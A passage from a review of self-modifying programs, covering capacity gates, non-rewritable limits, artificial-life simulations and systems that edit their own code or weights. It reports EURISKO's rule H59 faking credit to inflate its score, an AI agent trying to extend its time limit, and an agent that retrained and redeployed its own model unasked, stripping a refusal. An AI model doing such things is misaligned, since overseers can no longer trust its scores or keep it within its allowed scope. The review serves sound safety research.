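- the agent changes one kind of component at a time, such as its set of predictors or its training method;
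- the number of examples is what matters, and computing time is not.

In the model, the agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit raises its utility immediately.

The result that self-modification will actually destroy reliable learning requires two more conditions. An edit that raises capacity without worsening the fit must always be available, and the agent's utility must reward capacity for its own sake. The second condition seems like a strong assumption, since an agent that cared only about fit might stop editing itself once its fit was perfect. Wang and colleagues also make the weaker claim that any agent free to make capacity-increasing edits can still cross the boundary.

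The finite-state argument applies here too. A program with m bits of memory can represent at most 2^m predictors, and a set of that size has a VC dimension of at most m, so infinite capacity requires infinite memory. But even one gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and an agent that edits itself based on a few hundred test results has far too little data to justify that much capacity in the worst case. Neural networks often do well with far more capacity than worst-case theory would allow, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee but may still learn well.

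A proposed safeguard called Two-Gate accepts an edit only if it passes two tests. First, the new predictors must belong to a family chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K, a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Second, the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a high-confidence bound on the gap between measured and true error, and τ is a safety margin. The measurements before and after the edit can each be off by up to ε, so a measured drop of 2ε + τ means that the true error falls by at least τ.

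This also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 accepted edits. The test can be very strict, though. The bound ε grows with the square root of K and shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples. If we ignore constants and the confidence term, a cap of K = 100 with 10,000 validation examples gives an ε of 10 percentage points. An edit would then need a measured gain of 21 points to be accepted, which is more than the 20 points between the starting error and the lowest possible error.

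*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training. Human feedback and red-teaming, in which testers provoke bad behaviour, also supply a finite number of corrections. If an agent's capacity grows without constraint, those corrections may no longer carry over to untested cases.

### Limits that the program cannot rewrite

Memory quotas, time budgets and deletion of old copies limit different kinds of growth. A quota limits code, copies and stored data, but a program can still loop forever within it, as the Imp does. A time budget ends the loop, but memory may fill up first. If each doubling of the 80-instruction program took one second, it would fill 60,000 cells within ten seconds. The research agent in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) allows an experiment 300 to 600 seconds by default, so its separate 8 GB memory limit matters too. The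 agent also deletes each experiment's container afterwards.

Deleting old copies frees space but requires a way to choose which ones to delete. Removing the oldest first may destroy the version needed for a rollback. An earlier artificial chemistry removed programs at random to limit its population. Kruszewski and Mikolov object that this can disturb the system in arbitrary ways.

These limits are dependable only if the program cannot write to them. On the toy machine, COPY could overwrite a quota stored in a cell, and the AI Scientist's attempts to extend its time limit show that an agent may try something similar. Copying makes the problem worse because growth favours copies whose limits have failed. Suppose every copy of a program contains an instruction to stop multiplying at 100 copies, and an error removes that instruction from one of them. The others stop, but the faulty copy and its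 descendants keep multiplying and need at most ten doublings to fill Tierra's memory.

The capacity cap is vulnerable in the same way, because an agent that can edit the gate may gain utility by weakening it. Wang and colleagues require the gate to be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by a further gate that preserves the cap. The last option creates a regress, which they do not claim to have solved.

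Several recent agents have limits of this kind. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a sandbox that caps memory, processes and running time for the code an agent writes. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the agent can edit its own scaffold, but the system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the kernel, the fixed code that enforces the agent's spending limits. The spending cap stops an agent at its next call to the language model, so it would presumably not stop a script that copied itself without making such calls. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the coding agent adjusts its own time limit, but only up to a fixed ceiling.

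An outside limit also has to apply to the combined total of everything the program can start. A quota of one gigabyte per process achieves little if the program can start a thousand processes. Similarly, capping the VC dimension of each set of predictors does not cap the VC dimension of all the sets combined.

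## What happens in simulated worlds with and without write protection?

Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, have built several simulated worlds in which many small programs share one memory. Only some of these worlds let a program overwrite its neighbours, and comparing them with the rest is the closest thing available to a test of write protection. The test is rough, partly because the protection only applies against other programs. A program can still overwrite its own code in all three of the main worlds (Coreworld, Tierra and the 2024 "soups" of random programs).

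### Coreworld: no program owns its cells

The Coreworld simulator grew out of the game Core War. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes it under the name VENUS, but later papers call it Coreworld. It has a circular memory of 3,584 cells, uses the game's ten instructions and runs up to 220 processes at once. An instruction can write to any cell within a set distance, whatever is already there.

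Each cell holds a little energy, and an instruction runs only if the cells around it together hold enough. When a MOV instruction copies a cell, the copy has a 5% chance of becoming a random instruction. DAT instructions keep ending processes, so the simulator starts new ones at random places.

Some runs started from random memory with a single process. They mostly produced simple loops when energy was scarce, and loops also formed when energy was plentiful and writes were long-range. In one run of the second kind, 212 of the 220 processes were stuck on instructions that jump to themselves after 435,000 updates. (On the toy machine, a JUMP 7 in cell 7 would do the same.) A process can easily enter such a trap, but it can leave only if something changes the instruction. The traps therefore fill up over time, even though they never copy themselves. As they fill, fewer processes are left to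 execute MOV instructions, which could overwrite a trap and also cause the mutations.

Other runs started with a copy of MICE, the Core War tournament winner. MICE died out, as did every other program that people had designed for this world. With a 5% error rate, only about 66% of the copies of an eight-instruction program are perfect, and changing any instruction in MICE stops it from reproducing. But some of the broken copies contained a short loop that repeatedly copied a single instruction. These loops filled long stretches of memory with identical instructions, and in some runs a mixture of two instructions then spread from those stretches. In one run, MOV and SPL (which starts a new process) eventually occupied more than 1,600 of the 3,584 cells.

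The mixture lasts because its parts support each other in any order. A MOV usually copies another MOV or an SPL, and an SPL usually sends a new process to another SPL or a MOV. Damage to one cell matters little, and a neighbour will probably overwrite that cell soon. Rasmussen and colleagues note that the mixture expands instead of making a true copy of itself, so it is a copier only in a loose sense.

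Some runs that started with MICE ended differently. One filled 2,859 cells with CMP, an instruction that compares two cells. Another ended with 1,323 copies of ADD and only 78 active processes. Such collapses usually happened when MOV had almost disappeared.

Rasmussen and colleagues also varied how far away in memory an instruction could read or write. In runs that started from random memory, a shorter reach seemed to produce more interesting structures. This hints that limiting writes can help, but the shorter reach limited reads too. In the runs with MICE, however, the most interesting structures needed a reach of at least about a hundred cells.

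### Tierra: each program has its own block

Ray knew that programs in Core War-style simulations tend to wreck each other when they meet, and he gave every program in Tierra a block of memory that only that program can write to. To reproduce, a program obtains a second block and builds its offspring there. When the two divide, the parent can no longer write to the offspring's block. Any program can read and run code anywhere in memory, including code that belongs to other programs.

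Tierra's first program, called the ancestor, only reproduces. Of its 80 instructions, 48 have no effect when executed and serve as labels. Different patterns of four of these instructions mark the program's beginning, its end and its copying routine. A program finds a routine by searching nearby memory for the right pattern. The ancestor calculates its length from the labels at its beginning and end, obtains a block of memory that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and divides. The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813.

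After about 400,000 instructions, around 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill 80% of memory, and the simulator begins deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when it causes an error and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early, but old ones are generally deleted too. Deletion frees a program's memory without clearing it, so other programs can still run the code left there.

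Write protection does not apply to mutations. The simulator flips one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error. Instructions also occasionally give slightly wrong results. A program that never reached the top of the queue would still mutate until it stopped working.

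Two communities died out after long runs in which the programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Copying a 1,000-instruction program introduces between 0.4 and 1 errors on average, so few copies are perfect. In one of the two communities, the last programs that could reproduce had only sterile offspring. A third community died out abruptly when the mutation rate was high.

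### Parasites that leave their hosts' code intact

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind arises when a single bit flips in instruction 42 of the ancestor and turns the label for the copying routine into the label for the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine.

Such an offspring cannot reproduce alone. But its search for the missing routine usually covers 200 to 400 instructions and may find the label in a neighbouring program. If so, the offspring acts as a parasite, using the neighbour's routine to copy itself. It does not change the host's code, and harms the host only by competing for memory and processor time.

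Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to these parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which take over the processors of parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control instead of returning it to the parasite. It jumps to code that loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite.

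All this happens without any program writing to another's block. The parasite's instructions are all still in place, but its processor now works for a different program. So write protection can preserve a program's code without keeping that code in control of its processor, at least if the program runs code that belongs to others.

Parasites also seemed to preserve variety. Ray started a community with programs of 20 different sizes, and only the eight smallest sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 sizes were left after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's.

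### Copiers from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) used neither an ancestor nor write protection. Its main experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. In each round, or epoch, the simulator pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited time and splits it again. The running code can change any byte in either half, and the simulator does not use a score to reward any kind of program.

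The main language extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing. Copiers took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

The soup changed over about as often without background mutation as it did at the default mutation rate of 0.024%. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, it changed over in around 50% of runs.

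In runs of only 128 epochs, copiers took over 3 times in 1,000. Adding one hand-written copier at the start raised the rate to 22%, so even a working copier usually failed to establish itself. If a copier is in the second half of a pair, the other program runs first and may destroy it. Once a copier is established, it spreads by doubling, so the time it needs to fill half the soup grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs.

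The choice of language strongly affected whether copiers appeared. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. Copiers also appeared in machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. Copiers are possible in SUBLEQ, and they often took over when the researchers added one by hand. But the shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. They suspect that this length largely, but not fully, explains why none appeared on their own.

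### Finding a copier and spreading it

The 2024 experiments detected copiers by measuring how well the whole soup could be compressed, which reveals a copier only after it has spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used a detector that tests individual programs. It runs each program through five rounds of copying next to random partners, repeats this several times, and checks whether the same bytes survive. This let the researchers compare the soup with generating programs at random.

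| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs editing themselves and each other in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

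Copiers appear in the soup about six times faster than under uniform random sampling. Sampling that favours instructions is much faster still, but it needed some knowledge of the language. The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Still, the 2024 paper's conclusion that copiers arise mostly through self-modification now looks too strong, since random generation can produce them without it.

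Self-modification does seem to matter for how copiers spread. Knierim and colleagues also tried blocking some writes. They tracked how strings of bytes were built from earlier copies and limited how complex this history could become. If an interaction exceeded the limit, the simulator cancelled it and restored both programs. Copiers still appeared, more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup.

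This experiment is probably better evidence about the effects of blocking writes than any comparison between Coreworld and Tierra, because the soup was otherwise the same. But the rule depended on the history of the bytes and not on whose code they replaced, so it would have blocked a useful copy as readily as a destructive one.

### What free overwriting preserves

Unrestricted overwriting can also lead to stable code. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) simulated 524,288 Z80 programs of 32 bytes each and gave them mathematical tasks. A program that solved its task was always selected for an interaction, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the task did not copy the program, so a solution could spread only if the program could also copy itself.

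The first copiers to spread used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. They had no room for solutions and displaced programs that had them, so the number of tasks solved fell. Later copiers used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free. They also tolerated mutations better. As they took over, the number of solved tasks recovered and then grew.

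The second kind of copier took over even without the tasks, but more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives, a more complicated copying loop evolved instead. Without the tasks, that loop had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

In these soups, as in Coreworld's MOV-SPL mixture, stability comes largely from having many copies. A broken copy does little harm if a neighbour can overwrite it with a working one. But the code that survives is the code that copies well, so a program that solves its task perfectly but cannot copy itself will eventually disappear. Having many copies is therefore a poor substitute for write protection when someone wants a particular program to keep doing a particular job.

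### Why the comparison is weak

Tierra and Coreworld differ in many ways besides write protection, so write protection may not explain why Tierra's ancestor gave rise to a lasting population while MICE died out in Coreworld.

| | Coreworld | Tierra | *Computational Life* soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to a program's code | Any instruction within range | The program itself, and its parent before they divide | The program itself and its current partner |
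| Starting point | Random memory, with or without MICE | One 80-instruction copier | Random programs |
| Random changes | 5% of copied instructions, and new processes | Bit flips and faulty instructions | 0.024% background mutation, or none |
| Limit on running | Local energy | Time slices | A step limit for each pair |
| Deletion of programs | None | From the top of a queue | None |

The difference in copying error rates alone might explain the result. Coreworld's rate is 50 to 125 times Tierra's. If Tierra miscopied 5% of instructions, fewer than 2% of the ancestor's copies would be perfect, and the ancestor would probably die out too, however well the simulator protected its block.

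Tierra and Core War also have different instruction sets. Ray designed Tierra's 32 instructions to tolerate mutation, and left out the numbers that Core War instructions contain. Ray estimated that some versions of the Core War language have about 10^11 possible instructions, if each combination of instruction and numbers is counted separately. A random change is much more likely to ruin a program in such a language than in Tierra's.

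Tierra's deletion queue may do more than write protection to prevent inescapable loops. In Coreworld, a process stuck on a self-jump stays there until something overwrites the instruction. In Tierra, a program stuck in a loop would usually get older, reach the top of the queue and be deleted to make room for another.

Simple copiers can also take over without overwriting anything. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older simulation by Walter Fontana in which one program takes another as its input and produces a new program. Both originals stay unchanged, and the simulator removes a program to keep the total constant. The whole population often turned into copies of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so produces another copy of itself when given one.

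A later version of Fontana's system, AlChemy, works in much the same way. In *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025) added programs that test others and copy those that pass. This can help rare useful functions spread, but can also spread "trickster" functions, which pass the tests without doing what the researchers wanted. Keeping existing code unchanged prevents damage to it, but other programs can still crowd it out.

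Even the worlds without write protection depend on fixed code. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the *Computational Life* soup runs on a fixed interpreter, the program that carries out the others' instructions. The same is true of Coreworld and Tierra. A program in the soup might ruin every byte of its partner, but it can't change what an instruction means, how the simulator chooses pairs or when a run stops. So these worlds can't show what would happen if programs could rewrite those rules.

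### A better experiment

A controlled comparison would use one simulator and change only the rule about writes. The instructions, starting memory, energy, mutation rate and deletion would stay the same, with perhaps a thousand runs for each rule. Three rules seem worth comparing:

- Any program can write anywhere.
- Only a program's owner can write to its block, as in Tierra.
- A running program cannot change its own code either, but can write the code of its offspring.

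The last rule is the most relevant to self-modifying programs because it protects a program from its own mistakes. The researchers would also need to decide what happens when the simulator refuses a write. If the refusal counted as an error, Tierra's rules would move the program closer to deletion. It would help to record how long the first copier takes to appear and whether it spreads. When a program loses essential code, the record should show whether another program's write, its own write or a mutation caused the loss.

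The rule must also let programs reproduce. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, prove that complete separation can make this impossible. They construct a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule, in which moving "heads" compute. Each head marks the cells it visits and halts at once if it reaches another's marks. This world can perform any computation that an ordinary computer can, but no active pattern in it can produce an unlimited number of active copies of itself. The restriction is much stricter than write protection, because a head cannot even use what another has written. Programs in Tierra can reproduce because the parent can write in the offspring's block until they divide.

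## What happened when learning programs edited their own code?

In the simulated worlds, code changed through mutation or blind copying. A learning program edits its code to get better at a task, and usually tests whether the edit helped. Its edits should therefore be better than random ones, but testing adds a new weakness, because a program that can write anywhere may raise its score by changing the records it is calculated from, without getting better at the task.

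### EURISKO's rules

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, that would help it find more. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began the project in 1976. The program worked on subjects from number theory to microchip design. The fleets it designed for the science-fiction war game Traveller won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982.

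EURISKO stored knowledge as units, which were records with named slots. A weapon in the war game was a unit, and so was each rule, with slots for its conditions and actions. Rules could examine, change and create units, including other rules. Lenat deliberately made no distinction between rules about a subject and rules about rules.

Each unit had a Worth, a score from 0 to 1000 that EURISKO adjusted according to how useful the unit had been. For example, the unit for an energy gun lost 100 points after EURISKO spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little. When several rules applied, EURISKO tended to choose those with higher Worth.

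This sometimes worked very well. A rule called H12 had succeeded many times, so another rule suggested making it more general. EURISKO replaced an AND with an OR in the test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the rule against replacing AND with OR and a variant of one other.

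The size of the pieces of code being edited strongly affected whether the edits worked. Early versions of EURISKO stored each rule as two large blocks of Lisp code, and edits to them nearly always produced useless rules. Lenat then divided each rule among many specialised slots, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits began to succeed often, partly because a slot's type indicated what its code was for and what form it should take.

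### A rule that claimed credit for other rules' work

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not understand why it scored so well until he monitored it closely and saw that, whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose twenty other rules each make one valuable conjecture. Each of them earns credit once, while H59 earns it twenty times without discovering anything.

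H59 could put false entries in the data used to calculate its score, so making the scoring code read-only would not have been enough. The system would also have needed to check the entries, perhaps by recording which rule was running when each conjecture appeared, and to prevent the rules from changing the check or its records.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The reasoning seems sound, but the evidence that this protected layer worked is weak. Lenat's paper is a designer's account of his own system. It includes no controlled comparison of EURISKO with and without the layer, and no count of how often such tricks occurred before and after he added it.

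### A rule against machine-made rules

In an experiment Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised," EURISKO produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

If the machine-made rules were deleted in random order, half of the others would on average go before it. With eleven such rules in total, an average of five would be lost first, and there would be a 1 in 11 chance of losing all ten others.

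A protected layer would not necessarily help here. EURISKO had to be able to delete bad learned rules, so the learned rules could not be read-only. A saved copy of them would have made the deletions reversible.

### Damage to the language underneath

Lenat had also represented EURISKO's control code as units, so the program could improve it. This code chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a rule to apply. According to Lenat, EURISKO's attempts to modify this code "always resulted in bugs". Explicit control code was still useful in other ways. For instance, EURISKO recorded how much time and space each function normally took, which helped it notice when it might be in an infinite loop.

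EURISKO could edit some of its ordinary functions too. It had units for about 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of Lisp it ran on, and for about half of its own functions. The Interlisp function EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL tests whether their contents match, so two separate copies of the list (1 2) are EQUAL but not EQ. EURISKO found that EQ was a faster special case of EQUAL, and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs.

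EURISKO then discovered that the objects on which the two tests always agree are Lisp's atoms, the basic items, such as names, from which lists are built. Once it had this concept, EURISKO was able to destroy its own Lisp environment by overwriting a field called CDR in atoms. In a list, CDR leads to the next item, but in an atom it may hold information that Lisp needs. Lenat reports that the damage was hard to prevent once EURISKO could cause it.

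A program's essential code includes the language it runs on. Programs in the *Computational Life* soup could damage each other but not their interpreter. EURISKO could damage the Lisp system that ran it, and protecting a layer of EURISKO's own code would not have prevented this unless that layer also controlled writes to Lisp's data.

EURISKO also had outside help during the war-game project, which took 1,300 hours of processor time. About every 12 hours of that time, Lenat reviewed the results, removed rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament victory and EURISKO 40%. The project is therefore weak evidence that a program with this much freedom could keep working properly without supervision.

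### Gödel Agent

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a language-model agent similar freedom to change its own Python code. The agent and the later Darwin Gödel Machine are both named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Gödel Agent relies on trial and error instead of proof.

The agent has a policy, the code that solves the task, and an improvement module, the code that rewrites the policy. In a system with a fixed improvement method I, the policy π changes like this, where r is the latest score:

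π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t))

The method I is the same at every step. In Gödel Agent, it has a time index too, because each version of the module can write the next:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g)

Here g is the goal, such as solving maths problems as accurately as possible. At each step, the language model chooses from four basic actions:

- read the agent's current code, including the improvement module;
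- run the policy on the task and get a score;
- rewrite the policy, the improvement module or both;
- continue to another round of improvement.

The agent changes its functions directly in the memory of the running program. Its main function calls itself at the end of each round instead of repeating a loop, so the next round uses the new code. If an action causes an error, an error handler cancels the rest of the round and passes the error message to the next one. Without the error handler, the agent's final score on MGSM, a set of multilingual maths problems, was 49.4% instead of 64.2%.

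Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often the agent harmed itself. Four trials ended unexpectedly, 92 had temporary drops in performance, and 14 finished with a worse score than the initial policy. The unexpected endings typically came after the agent changed its improvement module in a way that made further improvement impossible. The toy program also lost its modifier when it overwrote its repair instruction, but it kept running.

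The temporary drops mattered less, since the agent usually recovered by changing direction or going back to an earlier version. The 14 bad results are more worrying than the four terminations, because at least ten of those 14 trials ran to the end and still left the agent worse off.

A 4% termination rate would be high for a program meant to run for a long time. Runs in the main experiments had at most 30 rounds. If the 100 trials had the same limit and all reached it, the risk per round was about 0.14%. At that rate, an agent would have about an 87% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 26% chance of surviving 1,000. These figures are rough because they rest on only four terminations, and the true rate per trial could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The models of 2024 were also much weaker programmers than those of 2026.

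### Comparison with a fixed improvement method

Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, an earlier system whose improvement method is fixed. Both used the language model GPT-3.5 in the tests.

| Test | Subject | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM | Multilingual maths | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU | Questions from many fields | 69.6 | 70.9 |
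| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent scored higher than Meta Agent Search on all four benchmarks, but only the difference on MGSM is large. The scores for Meta Agent Search come from its developers' paper, and the two systems differ in their prompts, tools and search methods as well as in what they can edit. So the comparison shows that an agent with an editable improvement module can do at least as well as one particular fixed method, but not that being able to edit the module caused the gain.

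When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on the agent, its MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because it used stronger models, such as GPT-4o. This was a sensible way to get more answers right, but it makes the score a poor measure of how good the agent had become at rewriting itself.

The agent made a more impressive change in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve how it used the language model, it replaced that code with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle. This changed the policy, so an agent with a read-only improvement module could presumably have done the same.

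### A language model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had models edit their own weights. They used the open-weight Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python session in which it could change the weights. The rules excluded ordinary training, so the model had to work out the changes itself and write code to make them.

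The model could run its weights up to 20 times per session. It could use a run to answer practice problems with and without its edit, or to read its hidden states, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Each edit applied only to the version under test, so the weights the model used to make edits never changed during a session. The researchers also blocked changes to a few parts of the network, including the output layer.

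One kind of edit weakens a layer's output in a chosen direction. Let W be the matrix that produces the output, u the unit vector in that direction, and α the fraction to remove. The edit replaces W with W − αuuᵀW. For any input x, the component of the output along u shrinks from uᵀWx to (1 − α)uᵀWx, and the part perpendicular to u stays the same.

The largest model used this on a problem it had found in its own answers. Most of the answers it finished were right, but many ran on until they hit the length limit. It found a direction in its hidden states that separated the finished answers from the ones that hit the limit, and weakened that direction by 5% in layer 8. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

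Fan and colleagues then added an outside check. Before the model submitted an edit, the framework tested it once on reserved practice problems that the session could not read, and the model decided what to do with the result. These are the first eight sessions, with gains in percentage points:

| Session | Gain on reserved problems | Decision | Gain on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Submit | 0.5 |
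| 2 | 6.6 | Submit | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit left to test | Withdraw | None |
| 5 and 6 | 0.2 each | Withdraw | None |
| 8 | 2.5 | Submit | 6.6 |

The edit from session 8 changed a single setting by the same amount in 48 layers and raised accuracy to 63.8%. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The check on reserved problems was only a rough guide. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same gain on those problems, but on new problems one brought a large improvement and the other brought one small enough to be due to chance.

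Each submitted edit replaced the one before it, and the accuracy of the model in use rose every time. The procedure did not guarantee this rise, because it compared each edit with the original weights and not with the edit already in use. In session 8, an edit that raised accuracy by 2 points could have passed the check and replaced the one that had raised it by 4.

Every session also started from the original weights. So the results show that a model can make one good edit to itself, but not that it could build hundreds of edits on top of one another, which is where small risks add up.

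In an earlier session, the model decided to withdraw an edit to ten matrices after its broader tests did not support it. Its final message contained code to remove the edit, but the framework did not run code from the final message in that session, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues counted it as withdrawn because that was the model's stated decision. A system that automatically deployed whatever was in storage would have installed the rejected edit.

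### Repairing a damaged copy

To test repair, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of each model by replacing eight rows of one matrix with random noise. In the largest model, these rows contain 139,264 weights, or about five in every million of the model's weights. Noise with 20 or 60 times the normal spread of the weights had little effect on accuracy. At 200 times, the copy solved no problems.

The largest model's only information was that some values in the copy were wrong. For each of many matrices, the model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 new problems rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised the copy's accuracy on image problems from 7% to 70%.

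Capping values in only the damaged matrix would have brought the copy to 55%. The model had found the fault, but its unnecessary changes to the other 19 matrices lowered the result by 22 percentage points.

The model that made this repair was undamaged. A model running on the damaged weights probably could not have diagnosed anything, since the damaged copy could not solve even easy maths problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping an intact modifier outside the damaged code than for the idea that a program can recover after breaking itself.

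### Smaller models that failed

The three smaller models had the same task and tools but did much worse.

- The 2-billion model made no edit. Nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model without weights it could change.
- The 4-billion model ran 17 tests that compared its edited and original weights. The original solved 40% to 50% of the problems each time, and the edited version solved none. It nevertheless kept adding changes, and withdrew them only at the end of the session.
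- The 9-billion model mostly added random noise to its weights, and tested the results only on problems that it already got wrong. It submitted its edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

None of the smaller models repaired its damaged copy. Each had only one full session on its own weights, so it is hard to say how reliably models of these sizes fail.

The 9-billion model mistakenly chose tests on which its score started at zero, so they could not have revealed any loss of accuracy. The reserved-problem check that Fan and colleagues later gave the largest model would almost certainly have exposed the damage, although the model would still have had to act on the result.

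The first sessions also relied partly on good behaviour, because nothing stopped the models' code from reading files outside their working folders. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found that none had opened a weight file or a held-out problem. They sealed off the Python session before the eight later sessions, a better setup for a model that might look for shortcuts, as H59 did.

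### A maintenance agent that replaced its own model

Fan and colleagues asked their models to modify themselves, but *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the AI security lab Irregular, describes an agent that modified itself without being asked. Irregular used the same open-weight model to power a coding agent and an application that translated plain English into a made-up query language. The application got every test query wrong, and the researchers asked the agent to make it handle them correctly.

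The agent could change the application's code, but it also had access to the model's weights and training tools and could deploy a new model. It identified the model it shared with the application as the source of the errors, trained it further and deployed the result. This routine repair therefore also changed the model that future copies of the agent would run on.

Agents were more likely to suggest training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or code pointed to it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

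Irregular also looked at what else such training could change. In one demonstration, the new model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. A test of database queries would probably not reveal either change, even if the agent ran it honestly and the score improved.

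The experiments show that permission to fix an application can amount to permission to rewrite the agent, if both depend on the same editable model. They do not show how common this is in real companies, because the researchers built the system so that the agent could reach everything it needed. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model separately from how people evaluate and approve the new version. Read-only weights would have blocked the replacement while still letting the agent repair the application's code.

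### Where the damage occurred

| System | What it could edit | Who judged the edits | Self-damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Rules, scores, control code and parts of Lisp | Its own rules, simulated battles and Lenat | Edits to control code always caused bugs; no rate for the rest |
| Gödel Agent | Its policy and improvement module | The agent, using scores on validation problems | 4 of 100 trials terminated and 14 finished worse |
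| Largest Qwen3.5 model | Most weights of the version under test | The model, later with an outside check | None of its four submitted edits lowered accuracy |
| Smaller Qwen3.5 models | The same | The models | One of three submitted an edit that ruined it |
| Irregular's agent | The application and the shared model | The agent, using local tests | Loss of a refusal and retention of sensitive data in demonstrations |

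These rates are not a fair way to rank the programs. A trial of Gödel Agent could include many rewrites, while a Qwen3.5 session ended with at most one submitted edit. The technology also ranges from hand-written Lisp to the language models of 2026.

The systems differed in whether a bad edit could damage the part that makes edits. Gödel Agent's terminations typically followed changes to the code that makes further changes, and EURISKO's changes to its control code always went wrong. In the weight-editing sessions, a bad edit could not disable the model making the edits. The 9-billion-parameter model ruined the version under test but could still finish its session and write a final report. With a better test, it could also have withdrawn the edit.

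Keeping the modifier fixed therefore seems to help prevent termination, but it does little about edits that leave a program running and make it worse. Catching those edits depends on the evaluator, and in most of these experiments the program strongly influenced the evaluation. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies independent validation as one of the central constraints on self-improving systems. It concludes that some systems can keep useful changes and even improve how they make later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

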